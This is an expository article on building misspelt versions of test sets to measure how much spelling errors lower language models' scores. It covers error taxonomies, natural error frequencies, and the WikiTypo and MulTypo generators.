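# Rule-based spelling errors for testing how well language models cope with misspelt text

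## Kinds of spelling error and how a test is made from them

Developers use test sets to measure how well language models answer questions, sort documents, translate and do other tasks. Each item in a test set pairs a text with a right answer. Most test sets contain clean text, but much of what people type contains errors, so a score on clean text may overstate how well a model will do in use.

To measure how much spelling errors affect a model's score, a researcher can run an existing test set through a generator, a program that inserts spelling errors by rule and leaves the right answers unchanged. Each item then has a clean and a misspelt version. Any difference in score between the two comes from the errors, apart from randomness in the model's output. The method takes little work, and the researcher decides which errors go in and how many.

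Computer scientists have worked on misspellings since the 1960s, at first to correct them. In *Misspellings in natural language processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2026) survey the research since 2009 and report that earlier researchers mostly built systems that could withstand misspellings, while a growing number of papers now measure how well large language models cope with them.

The sentence "I had already filled in a lot of the form" can carry each of four kinds of error in turn:

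| Kind of error | The sentence with the error |
|---|---|
| Common typo | I had already filled in a lot of *teh* form. |
| Split error | I had *al ready* filled in a lot of the form. |
| Segment error | I had already filled in *alot* of the form. |
| Real-word error | I had already filled in a lot of the *from*. |

A common typo is a misspelling that people make often. A generator takes it from a list of recorded errors or produces it by a rule about typing. A split error is a space inside a word. A segment error is a missing or misplaced space between words, as in "alot" or "mor efun" for "more fun". Some authors call a missing space a run-on or a concatenation, and some use "segmentation error" for splits as well. A non-word error, such as "teh", produces a string that no dictionary contains, so a spellchecker that only looks words up will catch it. The same spellchecker will miss a real-word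 error, which puts another valid word in place of the one the writer meant, such as "from" for "form".

### Two questions behind the four kinds

This list of four mixes two independent questions: whether the error involves a space, and whether the result is a valid word. Ingels (1996), in a thesis on the automatic correction of typed text, kept them apart and noted that splits and run-ons, too, can produce real words. Crossing the two questions gives this table:

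| | Result is not in the dictionary | Result is in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| No space involved | "becoem" for "become" | "from" for "form" |
| Space involved | "sp ent" for "spent"; "alot" for "a lot" | "for got" for "forgot"; "inform" for "in form" |

A test with only four labels does not distinguish between the two cells in the bottom row. Splitting "spent" into "sp ent" leaves two fragments that are clearly not words, while splitting "forgot" into "for got" leaves two ordinary words, so the error shows only in the meaning of the text.

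Researchers also disagree about when a split word counts as a real-word error. Ingels requires at least one of the pieces to be a word, so "al ready" qualifies because "ready" is a word. Flor, Futagi and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English*, require every piece to be in the dictionary. *DPCSpell* (2022), a study of spelling correction for Bangla, uses separate labels for splits where both halves are valid, neither is, only the left is, or only the right is.

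For errors that people make, the choice of definition may matter little. Mitton (1987), in *Spelling checkers, spelling correctors and the misspellings of poor spellers*, analysed a large collection of errors from free writing, which Ingels describes as short handwritten essays by 15-year-olds. Splits made up 14% of the errors. In nearly all of them both halves were real words, and neither half was a word in only five cases. The pupils divided words where a division looked plausible, whereas a program that inserts a space at random will often produce non-words. "Forgot" has five places for a space and only one of them yields two words; "already" has six and none of them does. Random splits therefore belong mostly in the left-hand cell of the table, and the pupils' splits in the right-hand one.

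### Edit operations, slips and errors of knowledge

Below the level of kinds lie four edit operations, each of which changes a word by a single step. Applied to "become", they give:

- deletion: "becme"
- insertion: "becomne"
- replacement: "becime"
- transposition of two neighbouring letters: "becoem"

Combined, these operations can turn any string into any other. They describe how the letters changed, not whether the result is a word. A transposition can produce a non-word, such as "becoem" for "become", or a real word, such as "from" for "form".

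In 1986, Peterson calculated how often a single edit accidentally turns one word into another, and Ingels sets out the calculation. With an alphabet of 28 characters (26 letters, the hyphen and the apostrophe), a word of *n* letters has *n* possible deletions, 28(*n* + 1) insertions, 27*n* replacements and *n* − 1 transpositions, which add up to 57*n* + 27. A four-letter word such as "form" thus has 255 possible single-edit misspellings. Peterson generated every such misspelling for each word in a list of 369,546. Of some 205 million results, 988,192, or about 0.5%, were other valid words.

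That figure gives every word in the list equal weight, but short words are common in running text and have many neighbours one edit away. When Peterson weighted the words by frequency, the expected share of single-edit errors that produce a real word rose to as much as 16%. A generator that edits letters at random in ordinary prose will therefore produce some real-word errors, even if its author does not want them.

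Peterson assumed that the four operations were equally likely, for lack of reliable statistics, but counts of actual errors show unequal frequencies. Ingels cites a study by Pollock and Zamora of over 50,000 non-word errors in scientific databases. *Spelling Error Trends and Patterns in Sindhi* (Bhatti, Ismaili and colleagues, 2012) reproduces Peterson's own counts from two texts that college students had retyped: a set of US government documents and Webster's dictionary.

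| Text | Deletion | Insertion | Replacement | Transposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific databases | 34% | 27% | 19% | 12.5% |
| Government documents | 31.6% | 18.7% | 40.0% | 2.6% |
| Webster's dictionary | 34.4% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 13.1% |

Transposition is the rarest operation in all three. A generator that gives each operation an equal chance will swap letters about twice as often as these writers did and nearly ten times as often as the typists of the government documents.

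The rows fall short of 100% because some misspellings need more than one edit. Damerau found in 1964 that about 80% of misspelt words needed exactly one edit, and later work has often come close to that. Flor, Futagi and colleagues also found 80% in an earlier presentation of their data, *Patterns of misspellings in L2 English* (2013), where 16,908 of 21,142 non-word errors in examination essays were single edits. The rest include spellings as far from their target as "naiberhouad" for "neighborhood". In Mitton's school essays, a larger share of the misspellings, 31%, contained several errors.

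Edit operations also don't show the cause of an error. *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text* (Kukich, 1992), the main survey of the early research, distinguishes slips of the fingers from errors of knowledge. Typing "teh" is a slip by someone who knows how to spell "the", whereas someone who writes "conspiricy" probably does not know how to spell "conspiracy". Phonetic errors, such as "abiss" for "abyss", are a kind of knowledge error in which the writer spells by sound. They tend to distort a word more than slips do.

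Typing slips depend partly on the keyboard layout. Kukich reports a study of typists copying magazine articles in which 58% of letter replacements involved neighbouring keys. The experts' errors were mostly extra letters, inserted by striking two keys at once, while novices mostly hit the wrong key.

The distinction between slips and errors of knowledge is sound, but it is hard to apply to a given error. "Recieve" may come from not knowing the spelling or from typing two letters in the wrong order, and Kukich concludes that nobody can tell which from the string alone. Flor and colleagues do not try to guess causes. Generating errors is easier than analysing them because whoever designs the generator chooses the cause. A rule based on neighbouring keys imitates slips, while a list of recorded misspellings includes both errors of knowledge and slips common enough to have been recorded.

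### Finer schemes and what four kinds leave out

Näther (2020), in *An In-Depth Comparison of 14 Spelling Correction Tools on a Common Benchmark*, uses 12 categories. Four of them correspond roughly to the kinds above: non-word, real-word, split and concatenation. The others are:

- hyphenation: a hyphen left inside a word, as at the end of a printed line ("hy-phenation")
- compound hyphen: "high quality" for "high-quality"
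- capitalisation: "apple" for the company Apple
- archaic: a spelling that a reform has replaced
- repeat: the same word twice in a row
- punctuation: a misplaced comma or the wrong mark at the end of a sentence
- mention mismatch: the wrong pronoun, such as "she" for "he"
- tense: a wrong verb form, such as "splitted"

The 12 categories overlap. "She" for "he" is also a real-word error, as Näther acknowledges, and the label "split" covers both "sp ent" and "for got". The archaic category is there for completeness, since the benchmark contains no archaic words. The longer list mostly adds errors of grammar and typography, and there are reasons to leave those out of a spelling test. Flor and colleagues excluded repeated words, capitalisation, wrong inflections, and errors in prepositions and articles from their count of misspellings. A researcher who wants to know how a model copes with messy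 text in general will still want them included, because people who misspell also drop capitals and commas.

Other schemes divide the field along different lines. *DPCSpell* lists 14 types of error for Bangla, under the headings phonetic, visual, typographical, run-on and split-word. Visual errors, in which a writer confuses letters of similar shape, also matter in Sindhi, where many letters differ only in their dots. Bhatti and colleagues describe six classifications that coexist in the literature:

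- typing errors against spelling errors
- one mistake in a word against several
- short words against long ones
- errors in the first letter against later ones
- errors within a word against errors at its boundary
- non-words against real words

The same misspelling can be classified in all six ways at once. The four-way scheme uses only the last two, so two tests can both have results for "common typos" and still differ in how badly they damage each word.

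Much of the research on robustness has used an even narrower range of errors. Sperduti and Moreo list seven techniques for making artificial misspellings: shuffling all the letters of a word, shuffling all but the first and last, swapping two neighbouring letters, hitting a nearby key, and adding, deleting or replacing a character. All seven change the letters within a single word, without moving spaces or aiming to produce a valid word. They therefore fill only one of the four cells in the table of spaces and valid words, except when a random edit happens to produce a real word.

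### How often each kind occurs in natural text

Published counts of natural errors differ widely, and much of the difference comes from the kind of text. Ingels studied two sets of typed Swedish dialogues, CARS and TRAVEL, in which people asked about used cars or package holidays and a human operator playing the part of a computer system answered. Kukich examined conversations that deaf people had typed over the telephone network. Mitton's essays and the Cambridge applicants' essays that Wing and Baddeley studied in 1980 were handwritten. The largest collection, the ETS Spelling Corpus of Flor and colleagues, contains 3,000 essays typed without a spellchecker in the TOEFL and GRE examinations, mostly by people whose first language was not English.

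| Text | Words | Errors per 100 words | Real-word share of errors | Share involving a space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS dialogues | 3,139 | 2.9 | 7% | 33% |
| TRAVEL dialogues | 3,882 | 3.0 | 11% | 30% |
| Telephone conversations | 40,000 | 6 (non-words only) | not counted | 15% of non-word errors |
| School essays | 170,016 | 2.5 | 40% | 17% |
| Cambridge applicants' essays | over 80,000 | 1.5 | at least 30% | not reported |
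| ETS Spelling Corpus | 963,840 | 2.7 | 18% | at least 7% |

(Ingels prints the error rate for the school essays as 0.25%, but 4,218 errors in 170,016 words make 2.5%, the rate that Kukich gives.)

Differences in definition explain part of the spread in the real-word column. Mitton's 40% includes wrong verb forms and missing plurals, such as "five other primary school", which many people would call grammar errors. Without them the share is 30%. The ETS figure of 18% is a minimum, because the annotators marked real-word errors when they noticed them, but nobody had yet asked them to search for every one. The ETS figure for spaces is also a minimum, because the corpus includes run-ons such as "niceday" among ordinary single-word errors.

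A larger dictionary also increases the number of real-word errors counted in a text, because it contains more of the misspellings. The ETS dictionaries include about 120,000 names, and since Hince is a surname, "hince" for "hence" counts as a real-word error. *Spellcheckers*, a history of such programs, gives the similar example of "the teacher tort us". A program whose dictionary includes the legal term "tort" will find nothing wrong, but one with a smaller dictionary without the term will flag it.

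The kinds of error also depend on how people write. In the telephone conversations, where people typed fast and did not revise, run-ons such as "yesthisis" made up 13% of the non-word errors and splits only 2%. In the handwritten essays, splits made up 14% and run-ons 3%. Hurried typists miss the space bar, while pupils writing by hand are unsure whether "myself" is one word or two. Ingels also suspects that the pupils, who had just taken a spelling test by dictation, were still spelling by sound. That would make them more likely to confuse words that sound alike, and most such confusions are real-word errors.

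Almost all the real-word errors in the Swedish dialogues were splits rather than one word typed for another. CARS had six, of which only one was a wrong word in the sense of "from" for "form". The other five were splits, including "40 000" for "40000" and odd uses of the slash. In TRAVEL all 13 were splits, mostly of compounds that Swedish writes as one word, like "boat-trips". The samples are also tiny. In one half of CARS, two careless people produced 10 of the 14 run-ons. The low share of 7% is therefore poor evidence about how often people type one word for another. The larger English collections are a better guide, and together they suggest that about a sixth to a third of natural errors produce valid words. Kukich expected the share to rise as spellcheckers spread, since they remove non-words but miss real-word errors.

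Flor and colleagues found that real-word errors occur in more frequent words than non-word errors do, as expected from Peterson's calculation. Real-word errors also change the first letter more often, in 12% of cases compared with 2.5% for non-word errors.

### From clean text to a test

Sperduti and Moreo sort misspelt test data by origin. Natural misspellings are errors that people made in the text where the researcher found them. Synthetic misspellings come from a procedure, such as swapping two letters. Hybrid misspellings are real errors that a program has inserted into other text by finding words that appear in a database of recorded errors and replacing them with one of the recorded misspellings. The labels identify how an error got into the text, not its form, since a person could have typed almost any synthetic error. Rule-based generators produce the synthetic and hybrid kinds.

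Natural errors would make the most faithful test, but they are rare enough in most text that a researcher must search a great deal of it to fill a test set, and there is usually no correctly spelt version of each item. Synthetic errors avoid these problems but introduce some distortion. Sperduti and Moreo report two comparisons. In a 2018 study of machine translation, synthetic errors did more damage than transplanted real ones. In a 2021 study of question answering, synthetic errors did slightly more damage on average than natural errors, some of which the researchers obtained by having people retype questions without correcting themselves. Both studies used models much older than today's, but they still give reason to suspect that a synthetic test exaggerates the harm.

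Generators differ in detail but share a sequence of steps:

1. Choose the items, and the part of each item to change. A builder may want errors in the question and none in the answer options.
2. Choose the words. The error rate, meaning the share of words changed, governs how many.
3. Choose the type of error for each word.
4. Choose the position in the word and make the change.
5. Check the result.

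Steps 2 and 4 involve assumptions that natural data can test. Some designers might leave short words unchanged because they assume people seldom misspell them. This holds for the scientific databases, where words of three or four letters accounted for 9.2% of misspellings. But in the telephone conversations, by Kukich's count, over 63% of the errors were in words of two to four letters. The common belief that people rarely get the first letter wrong also fits the databases better, since 3.3% of errors there involved the first letter, compared with 15% in the conversations.

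The check in step 5 is easy to overlook. Without it, a program that swaps the two *l*'s in "filled" counts an error even though the word is unchanged. A random edit may also turn one word into another, so Näther's generator labels each altered word by what it has become, whatever rule produced it. To create real-word errors deliberately, it uses a dictionary that links each word to others that are within two edits or sound similar. It also fixes the random seed, so that anyone with the same source text can reproduce the same errors.

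### The robustness drop

With both versions in hand, the researcher runs the model on each and subtracts. Sperduti and Moreo give the general form. Let *m* be the model, *e* the score on some measure such as accuracy, *x*ᵢ the clean text of item *i*, *x*′ᵢ its misspelt version and *y*ᵢ the right answer. Then

robustness drop = *e*(*m*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) − *e*(*m*, {(*x*′ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)})

A model that answers 80% of the clean items correctly and 74% of the misspelt ones has a robustness drop of 6 percentage points.

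Both terms use the same *y*ᵢ, so the formula assumes label preservation, meaning that the original answer is still correct after the change. An error that turns "now" into "not" can break this assumption. A model that reads the altered sentence literally is then marked wrong, and the drop overstates its weakness.

A drop in score can also hide how many of a model's answers changed. If errors cause a model to lose ten items and, by luck, to gain four others, the score falls by only six. Sperduti and Moreo describe a complementary measure that Anastasopoulos proposed in 2019, the percentage of items for which the model gives the same output on the clean and the misspelt text. He devised it for translation, but it works wherever a researcher can compare two outputs. It doesn't use correct answers, so it cannot distinguish harmful changes from lucky ones. The two measures are most informative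 together.

### Why a small typo can be a large change

Changing one letter makes little difference to a human reader but may make more to a language model. Most models process text as subword tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letter by letter. A program called a tokeniser first splits the text into these tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, builds the vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly joining the pair of pieces that most often occur next to each other in a large body of text, so frequent words end up as single tokens.

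"Become" is one such word. "Becoem" is too rare to have its own token, so the tokeniser builds it from shorter pieces, such as "bec" and "oem" (the exact split varies between tokenisers). The model then receives two fragments instead of one familiar token, and has to work out the word from them and the context. When "from" replaces "form", the model still receives one ordinary token, but it stands for the wrong word.

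Benamar and colleagues measured the effect on non-words in 2022, in work that Sperduti and Moreo summarise. They drew 100 misspelt words from each of three collections of French text and compared the token representations in two French models with those of the correct spellings. The average cosine similarity, on which identical representations score 100%, was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text. By that measure the misspelt and correct forms had little in common, at least before the models took the surrounding sentence into account. Some newer designs have no fixed vocabulary. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues presented in 2025, groups the raw bytes of a text into patches as it processes them, and on misspelt test items it matched or beat conventional models trained on far more text.

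## Common misspellings taken from lists: WikiTypo

The simplest way to get realistic errors is to reuse ones that people have already made. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of common misspellings so that programs can find and correct them, and a generator can use the same list to replace correct words with their misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo call the results hybrid misspellings, meaning real errors inserted into text where nobody made them.

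### One sentence, step by step

The source code of Android, Google's operating system for phones, includes an old copy of Wikipedia's list. Each line pairs a misspelling with its correction, as in "teh->the". Applied to the sentence "I think the government should fund their work", the method has four steps:

1. Invert the list, so that each correct word points to its recorded misspellings. "The" now points to "teh", "tghe", "tje" and others, and "government" to "goverment", "govenment" and five more.
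2. Look up every word of the sentence. Six of the eight have entries. "I" and "fund" have none, so they can never change.
3. For each word with an entry, decide at random whether to change it.
4. Replace each chosen word with one of its misspellings, again at random.

One run might give "I think teh goverment should fund their work", and another "I htink the government shoudl fund thier work".

The list doesn't include error frequencies, so a generator that picks at random writes "tjhe" as often as "teh". Some misspellings have several possible corrections, such as "fomr" ("from" or "form") and "sould" ("could", "should", "sold" or "soul"), so a model needs context to recover the word. A few entries are real-word errors, such as "loosing" for "losing". Others are segment errors, such as "tothe" for "to the", which a generator that looks up one word at a time never produces.

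The choice of list also determines how badly the errors damage each word. *Corpora of misspellings for download*, from Birkbeck, University of London, includes a version of Wikipedia's list with 2,455 misspellings of 1,922 words, little more than one per word. Its largest file has 36,133 misspellings of 6,136 words, about six per word. Many come from spelling tests that were far too hard for the children who took them, and one entry gives the letter "o" as an attempt at "accordingly". A generator that used this file would produce much harder text than one that used Wikipedia's list, although a researcher could truthfully say that both use real misspellings.

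### HELM and TextFlint

Several robustness tests used lists of common misspellings before WikiTypo. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) replaced words with misspellings from Wikipedia's list, and also used rules to insert, delete, repeat or replace single letters.

The best-known case is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), or HELM, a benchmark that scores many models on the same tasks. Its misspelling step inverts Wikipedia's list, adds plural forms, and tries to misspell each word with probability 0.1. The actual rate is lower because many words have no entry. It would average 7.5% in the sentence above.

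HELM's main experiments combine misspellings with other changes, so they don't isolate the effect of misspellings. They also put the text in lower case, change "it is" to "it's", and replace each space with one to three spaces. HELM's score differs from the robustness drop too, because a model gets credit for an item only if it answers both the clean and the altered version correctly. If a model answers 80 of 100 clean items correctly, but on the altered versions gets ten of those wrong and four others right, its robustness drop is six points. Its HELM score is 70, ten points below its clean score, because the four gains don't count.

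TextFlint, a toolkit for robustness tests released in 2021, has a function called SpellingError that misspells words using an error dictionary. It picks only from words that have an entry, and by default aims to change 30% of the words, with at least one change and at most ten. It also loads the dictionary in both directions, so it can correct a listed misspelling already in the source text instead of adding an error. Researchers whose source text contains some misspellings should turn that option off.

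The code cites *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018), which used a list from Oxford Dictionaries to add errors to training data. That paper assumes that adding spelling errors doesn't change a text's meaning, which is fair for "teh" but not for every entry on a list. The assumption matters more in testing than in training, because one changed meaning makes the answer key wrong.

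### How WikiTypo was mined

Hand-kept lists are small, and most languages have no good one. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built theirs automatically from Wikipedia's edit history, which stores every version of every page. They went through 320,000 pages and compared successive versions. When an edit removed one word and added another, they kept the pair if it met three conditions:

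- the two words are one edit apart by Levenshtein distance
- neither contains special characters
- each has at least two characters

The removed word counts as the misspelling and the added word as its correction. The resulting collection, WikiTypo, has 15,000 typos for German, 14,900 for French, 9,370 for English, 8,200 for Spanish, 4,060 for Turkish and 3,300 for Hindi.

The one-edit limit keeps out most rewording, since an editor who replaces "big" with "large" changes far more than one letter. But it also keeps out many typos. Levenshtein distance counts an insertion, deletion or replacement as one edit but a transposition as two, so the filter as described accepts "goverment" and rejects "teh", "thier" and "shoudl". It also rejects the roughly one in five misspellings that need more than one edit, which leaves only the mildest errors.

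To make a misspelt test set, the program replaces random words in each sentence with their listed errors. The ratio *r* = 0.2 sets the share of words to change, and *m* = 4 caps the number changed per sentence. A 10-word sentence can therefore receive two errors and a 20-word sentence four, but a 40-word sentence can also receive only four, or 10%. The actual error rates ranged from 8% to 15%, depending on the dataset and language.

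### Models, tasks and results

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested nine multilingual models in six languages on three tasks. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples of each task, then compared its scores on the clean and misspelt test sets.

- XNLI gives the model two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither.
- SNIPS contains requests to a voice assistant, which the model sorts into seven intentions, such as playing music. The original is in English, and the researchers made the other versions by machine translation.
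- WikiANN asks the model to find the names of people, places and organisations. The results cover five languages, without Hindi.

The researchers used WikiTypo to add errors to XNLI and SNIPS, but not to WikiANN. Some WikiANN items are only two or three words long, and most of the words are names, which rarely appear in the mined typos, so a list-based generator would have left much of the dataset unchanged. For WikiANN, they used NLPAug, a general tool for altering text, whose keyboard module replaces letters with those on neighbouring keys.

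The models range from 179 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The table gives the robustness drop in percentage points, averaged over the languages in which each model was tested:

| Model | XNLI (WikiTypo) | SNIPS (WikiTypo) | WikiANN (keyboard errors) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5-13B | 4.37 | 0.34 | 1.94 | 2.27 |
| mT5-300M | 4.48 | 0.94 | 2.01 | 2.47 |
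| mT5-3B | 5.14 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 2.64 |
| mT5-1B | 5.48 | 0.52 | 2.06 | 2.76 |
| mT5-580M | 5.87 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 2.95 |
| XLM-R (279M) | 6.12 | 0.54 | 3.43 | 3.29 |
| mBERT (179M) | 6.47 | 0.72 | 3.87 | 3.58 |
| Falcon-7B | 5.70 | 0.62 | 4.69 | 3.67 |
| BLOOM-7B | 5.38 | 0.59 | 8.32 | 4.27 |

The main results, in the last column, range from 2.3 to 4.3 points, but they combine errors from two generators, which affects the ranking. BLOOM comes last only because of the keyboard errors in WikiANN. On the two tasks with WikiTypo errors, it lost less than mBERT, even when the comparison is limited to the four languages in which BLOOM was tested. The researchers think BLOOM and Falcon are weak on names because they learned by predicting the next token, whereas mBERT and XLM-R learned by filling in gaps. That may be right, but it concerns finding names in text with keyboard errors, not common misspellings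 in general.

The small drops of the mT5 models on WikiANN should also be judged against their low scores on clean text, which were only 38 to 53 out of 100, compared with 90 for mBERT. Relative to their clean scores, the largest mT5 model and mBERT were equally robust. Both lost 4.3%, with the mT5 model falling 1.94 points from 45.20 and mBERT falling 3.87 points from 90.17.

Robustness to misspellings increased less consistently with model size than the paper's summary suggests. The largest mT5 model had the smallest drop in score, but the smallest model had the second smallest. The smallest model also had the lowest score on clean XNLI, 69% compared with 87% for the largest, so its score had less room to fall.

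#### Why inference suffered most

Scores fell by 4 to 6 points on XNLI and by less than one on SNIPS. The English error rate was 14% in both, but XNLI items are longer, so each English item received 3.8 errors on average, compared with 1.3 in SNIPS. Single words also matter more in XNLI, where the relation between two sentences can depend on one verb, while a SNIPS request to play an album usually contains several clues to its purpose. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The SNIPS scores are also too close to the maximum to rank the models. All of them scored about 98% or 99% on clean text, and Falcon's drop of 0.07 points in Spanish was a single item out of 1,400.

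WikiTypo errors caused the largest drop in English, where mBERT's XNLI score fell by 10.61 points, from 82.55% to 71.94%. mBERT scored highest in English on clean text, but the misspellings removed that advantage, leaving its scores in English, German, Spanish and French all between 71% and 73%. Among the mT5 models, the drop in English shrank from 10.20 points at 580 million parameters to 5.25 at 13 billion.

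To explain the drop in English, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues compared the kinds of word that had changed. The English test set had 4,475 errors in verbs, about twice as many as the Spanish, German or French one, and also the most errors in nouns. Nouns and verbs matter more to the meaning of a sentence than adjectives and adverbs do. English also had 1,646 errors in particles, a class that includes "not" as well as "to", while none of the other three languages had more than 269. If some of those errors turned "not" into "now" or "note", they may have changed the right answer, and part of the drop in English would be a fault of the test.

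#### Training on errors

The researchers also trained BLOOM on misspelt WikiANN data, which reduced the drop in score between clean and misspelt text from 6.12 to 3.36 points in English and from 9.64 to 4.92 in Spanish. Most of the English reduction came from doing worse on clean text, where the score fell by more than two points, while the score on misspelt text rose by only half a point. In Spanish, more than half of the reduction came from better performance on misspelt text. Reports of a robustness drop should therefore always include the clean and misspelt scores.

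### What a list leaves out

A list-based generator can only misspell the words on its list. Lists cover common words well, but not most names, technical terms or new words, and answers often depend on those. In a medical question, the generator might misspell "their" and "which" but leave the drug's name intact. This gap is not visible in the overall error rate. A larger list helps, but in WikiTypo even 320,000 pages yielded few misspelt names. A researcher can check coverage by counting how many of the words that matter to each answer are on the list.

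People also edit for reasons other than correcting typos. An editor who changes "has" to "had" after a company closes is updating a fact, but the pair passes all three of WikiTypo's filters. So does a change from one standard spelling to another, such as "colour" to "color". The paper's own examples of typos include two pairs of correctly spelt words: German "hörten" ("heard") for "hören" ("hear"), and French "veut" for "veux", both forms of the verb "want". WikiTypo therefore mixes non-word and real-word errors in unknown proportions, and a score on it cannot show which kind lowered a model's performance. Checking each entry against a dictionary would separate the two kinds, but it would not show whether the writer had made a mistake or the editor had changed the meaning.

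Wikipedia is also an unusual source of typos, because an error enters the collection only if a writer saved it and somebody later noticed and corrected it. People who type to a chatbot, by contrast, often write quickly and send messages without rereading them. Hurried typing also produces many run-ons, as in Kukich's telephone conversations, and WikiTypo's single-word pairs cannot represent them.

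Common misspellings may also be easy for models because models learn from web text, where "teh" and "goverment" occur many times. Wikipedia's list is also a public page, with the corrections alongside the errors. A test built from the list partly measures whether a model has seen these particular errors before.

### Spelling rules that imitate errors of knowledge

A rule can produce misspellings for words that are not on any list. An early example comes from TEMAA, a European project that evaluated spellcheckers. Its program ASCC, described in TEMAA's *Test Materials* (1997), could already imitate typing errors such as doubling a letter or hitting a neighbouring key. TEMAA's *The typology of errors* added rules for mistakes that Danish writers make when a word's spelling does not follow its sound.

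Each rule consists of a pattern, the sign ">" and a replacement. V stands for any vowel, C for any consonant, "&" for any letter, a hyphen for preceding letters, and a full stop for the beginning or end of a word. Some rules carry further conditions, which this table omits:

| Rule | What the writer gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| -nd > n | omits a silent *d* | "sansynligvis" for "sandsynligvis" (probably) |
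| -VrC > VC | omits an *r* before a consonant | "hierakisk" for "hierarkisk" (hierarchical) |
| -et. > ed | confuses similar-sounding endings | "betragted" for "betragtet" (considered) |
| &ce > &se | spells a loan word by sound | "nyanser" for "nyancer" (nuances) |
| .chV > sjV | spells a loan word by sound | "sjance" for "chance" |

The first rule applies to any Danish word with *nd* after its first letter, however rare. The last rule changes two letters, so WikiTypo's filter would reject its output. Rules can also follow observed error frequencies. Among 910 pupils who took a spelling test in 1979, errors involving the letter *r* made up 30% to 44% of all errors, depending on the region, and writing "re" for "rer" accounted for 39% of the *r* errors. A generator for that population should therefore make this mistake in roughly 12% to 17% of its errors.

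Such rules are weak because they match letters, while the mistakes depend on sound. Whether a *d* is silent can depend on a glottal stop or on the word's origin, and ASCC has no information about either. TEMAA accepted that some rules would produce errors unlikely to occur in real text, because leaving out known errors seemed worse. A list, by contrast, contains only errors that people have made, but it leaves out many others.

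TEMAA also had to check the output of the ten rules it tried. It compared each result with a list of valid words, and people then removed further unwanted results by hand. One rule shortened "rer" to "r" at the end of a word, which turns "kontrollører" ("conductors") into the singular "kontrollør". The researchers dropped this rule because it produced so many valid words and unintended errors.

They discarded valid words because a spellchecker that looks at one word at a time can't detect them. Those words are worth keeping in a test of language models, under a separate label. For example, Danish "hvis" ("whose") and "vis" ("certain") sound alike, and the rule that drops the silent *h* turns "hvis" into "vis", which is the kind of real-word error people make.

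Researchers still write rules of this type. In *DaLA*, Barmina, Norman and colleagues (2025) analysed the most common errors in written Danish, wrote 14 functions that insert them into correct sentences, and checked the results by hand and automatically. Their benchmark tests whether a model can tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, so an inserted error has to change the right answer, whereas in a robustness test it must leave the right answer unchanged.

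## Keyboard typos: MulTypo

Generators that imitate typing can misspell any word, including the names and technical terms that WikiTypo leaves unchanged. The simplest ones change letters at random, so they replace "e" with "z" as often as with "r", the key next to it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MulTypo, a generator whose rules instead depend on where the keys are and which hand presses them. It works in twelve languages, including English, French, Hindi and Georgian.

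### The algorithm

The user supplies a text and a typo rate between 0 and 1. MulTypo then takes these steps:

1. Multiply the rate by the number of words and round to the nearest whole number. This gives the number of typos.
2. Draw a word at random. A word *w* with |*w*| letters has the probability √|*w*| / Σ√|*w*|, where the sum runs over all words in the text.
3. Draw a position in the word. The first letter has weight 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
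4. Draw an edit operation. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, and deletion, replacement and transposition have 28.25% each.
5. Make the change, if the keyboard allows it. A replacement must come from the key directly to the left or right. An inserted letter also comes from a neighbouring key, as if the finger had hit two keys at once. A transposition must involve two letters that belong to different hands. If an operation is impossible or leaves the word unchanged, try another.
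6. Halve the word's weight and return to step 2, until the text has enough typos or the program has failed too many times.

MulTypo skips one-letter words and any word that contains a digit or a number word such as "three" or "million". Skipping numbers keeps the answer key correct, since a typo that turned 50 into 40 would change the solution to a maths problem.

### Probabilities for one sentence

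At a rate of 0.25, the eight words of "I think the government should fund their work" receive two typos. The last column below assumes that the first typo hit "government":

| Word | Square root of length | Chance of first typo | Chance of second typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| think | 2.24 | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| the | 1.73 | 11.0% | 12.2% |
| government | 3.16 | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| should | 2.45 | 15.5% | 17.2% |
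| fund | 2.00 | 12.6% | 14.1% |
| their | 2.24 | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| work | 2.00 | 12.6% | 14.1% |

("I" has only one letter, so it can't change, and the percentages leave it out.)

The square root reduces the effect of word length. "Government" is more than three times as long as "the" but only 1.8 times as likely to get the first typo.

If the program picks "should", the five letters after the *s* have chances of 13.3%, 16.7%, 20.0%, 23.3% and 26.7% of being chosen for the typo. At the *l*, a deletion gives "shoud", a replacement "shoukd" and an insertion "shoulkd". The *l* can also swap with the *d*, because different hands type them, which gives "shoudl", a misspelling on Wikipedia's list. "Shuold" is impossible because the right hand types both *o* and *u*. The rule about hands also allows "teh" and "thier", so MulTypo can produce common typos that WikiTypo's one-edit filter rejects.

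The algorithm does not check its typos against a dictionary, so some of them are real-word errors. For example, "fund" can become "find" because *i* is next to *u* on the keyboard. The first typo has about a 0.4% chance of making this change if both neighbours of *u* are equally likely. Swapping *o* and *r*, which are typed with different hands, can turn "form" into "from".

MulTypo can also make segment errors. Before a transposition, it adds the space after a word to that word, so the last letter and the space can swap. In one example from the paper, the German "der Teile" ("of the pieces") becomes "de rTeile".

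### Protected words and the actual error rate

The rule protecting numbers is both too broad and too narrow. It covers any word that contains a listed string, so it also protects "phone" (which contains "one") and "sentence" (which contains "ten"). The French list includes "un" and "cent", which protects "une" and "récent". But the English list leaves out "half", "quarter", "third" and "twice", which matter just as much in a maths problem. The paper's opening example is a problem about how many pieces of a puzzle remain after one person places a quarter of them and another places a third of the rest.

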